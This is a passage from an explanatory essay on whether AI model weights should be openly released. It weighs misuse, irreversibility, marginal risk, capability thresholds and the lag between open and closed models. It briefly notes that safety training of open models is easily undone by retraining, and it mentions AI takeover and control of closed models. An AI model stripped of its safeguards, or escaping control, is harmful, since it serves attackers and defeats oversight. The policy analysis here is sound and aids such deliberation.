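The main arguments against open release are that a developer can't stop people from misusing a downloaded copy and can't recall it. *Media Monitor* reports that researchers have found it surprisingly easy to retrain a safe open model to comply with harmful requests. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) adds that a developer can't make sure every copy receives safety updates.

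The letter's signatories accept this. They call the risks "real and distinct" and agree that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse, but they think defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. On the other side, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei rejects a ban and favors mandatory safety testing. *Beyond the Binary* proposes a similar compromise that would let developers release more as they demonstrate more safety. Both positions resemble the conditional statement that most of the 2023 experts accepted. In practice, the two sides therefore disagree largely about who must prove what, and at what level of capability.

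### Reasons that depend on a forecast

Some of these reasons apply to today's models, while others depend on what future models will be able to do.

| Reason | For or against open weights | Forecast it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Access, cost and control of data | For | Little or none |
| Outside scrutiny | For | Little or none |
| Defenders need comparable models | For | Whether new models will help defenders as much as attackers |
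| Concentration of power | For | How much of the economy will depend on AI |
| Misuse | Against | When open models will give attackers substantial help |
| Irreversibility | Against | What people will later get a published model to do |

Developers cannot take back a model's weights after publishing them, but this matters only if the model is dangerous or could become so. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) points out that improvements made after release can give a model abilities well beyond those its developer tested. Even a developer with good test results therefore has to forecast what others will do with the weights.

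The same work opposes releasing any model that can create weapons of mass destruction, and gives expert-level virology as an example of a dangerous ability. The effect of such a rule depends on how the ability is measured. A rule based on the written virology test would have blocked open release of a model like OpenAI's o3, but a rule based on the later laboratory trial with novices might have allowed it.

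The hacking abilities of open models may force a decision sooner. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* quotes Anthropic as supporting "open-weights models that don't have dangerous capabilities", and says the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. If that forecast is right, Anthropic's position will soon exclude the strongest open models. In late September 2026, Anthropic argued that GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, already posed a major cyberattack risk. Anthropic sells a competing closed model, so it has a commercial interest in that conclusion too.

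The expected lag between open and closed models also matters. By early 2025 there was broad agreement that a release should be judged by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose, according to the *International AI Safety Report*. For a single harm, this is

marginal risk = P(harm | release) − P(harm | no release)

Suppose publishing a model would raise the chance of a major cyberattack over the next year from 3% to 4%, a marginal risk of one percentage point. If another developer is certain to publish an equally capable model four months later, and the added risk is spread evenly over the year, the first release adds only about a third of a point. But the other developer can reason the same way, so each may decide that its own release changes little, even though together they add the full point.

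A longer lag between closed and open models can also make open release seem safer. Astral Codex Ten argues that if companies learned to control their closed models, the threat of an AI takeover from open ones would be limited, because the best closed models would stay about six months ahead. But nobody yet knows how to control such systems reliably, and the lead could shrink.

Forecasts of rapid progress can support either publishing or withholding model weights. If AI will soon do most valuable work, a published model could do far more damage if misused, but a few companies with the only strong models would also have far more power over everyone else. Two people who both expect human-level AI by 2030 can therefore disagree about open weights because they disagree about which danger governments could handle better.
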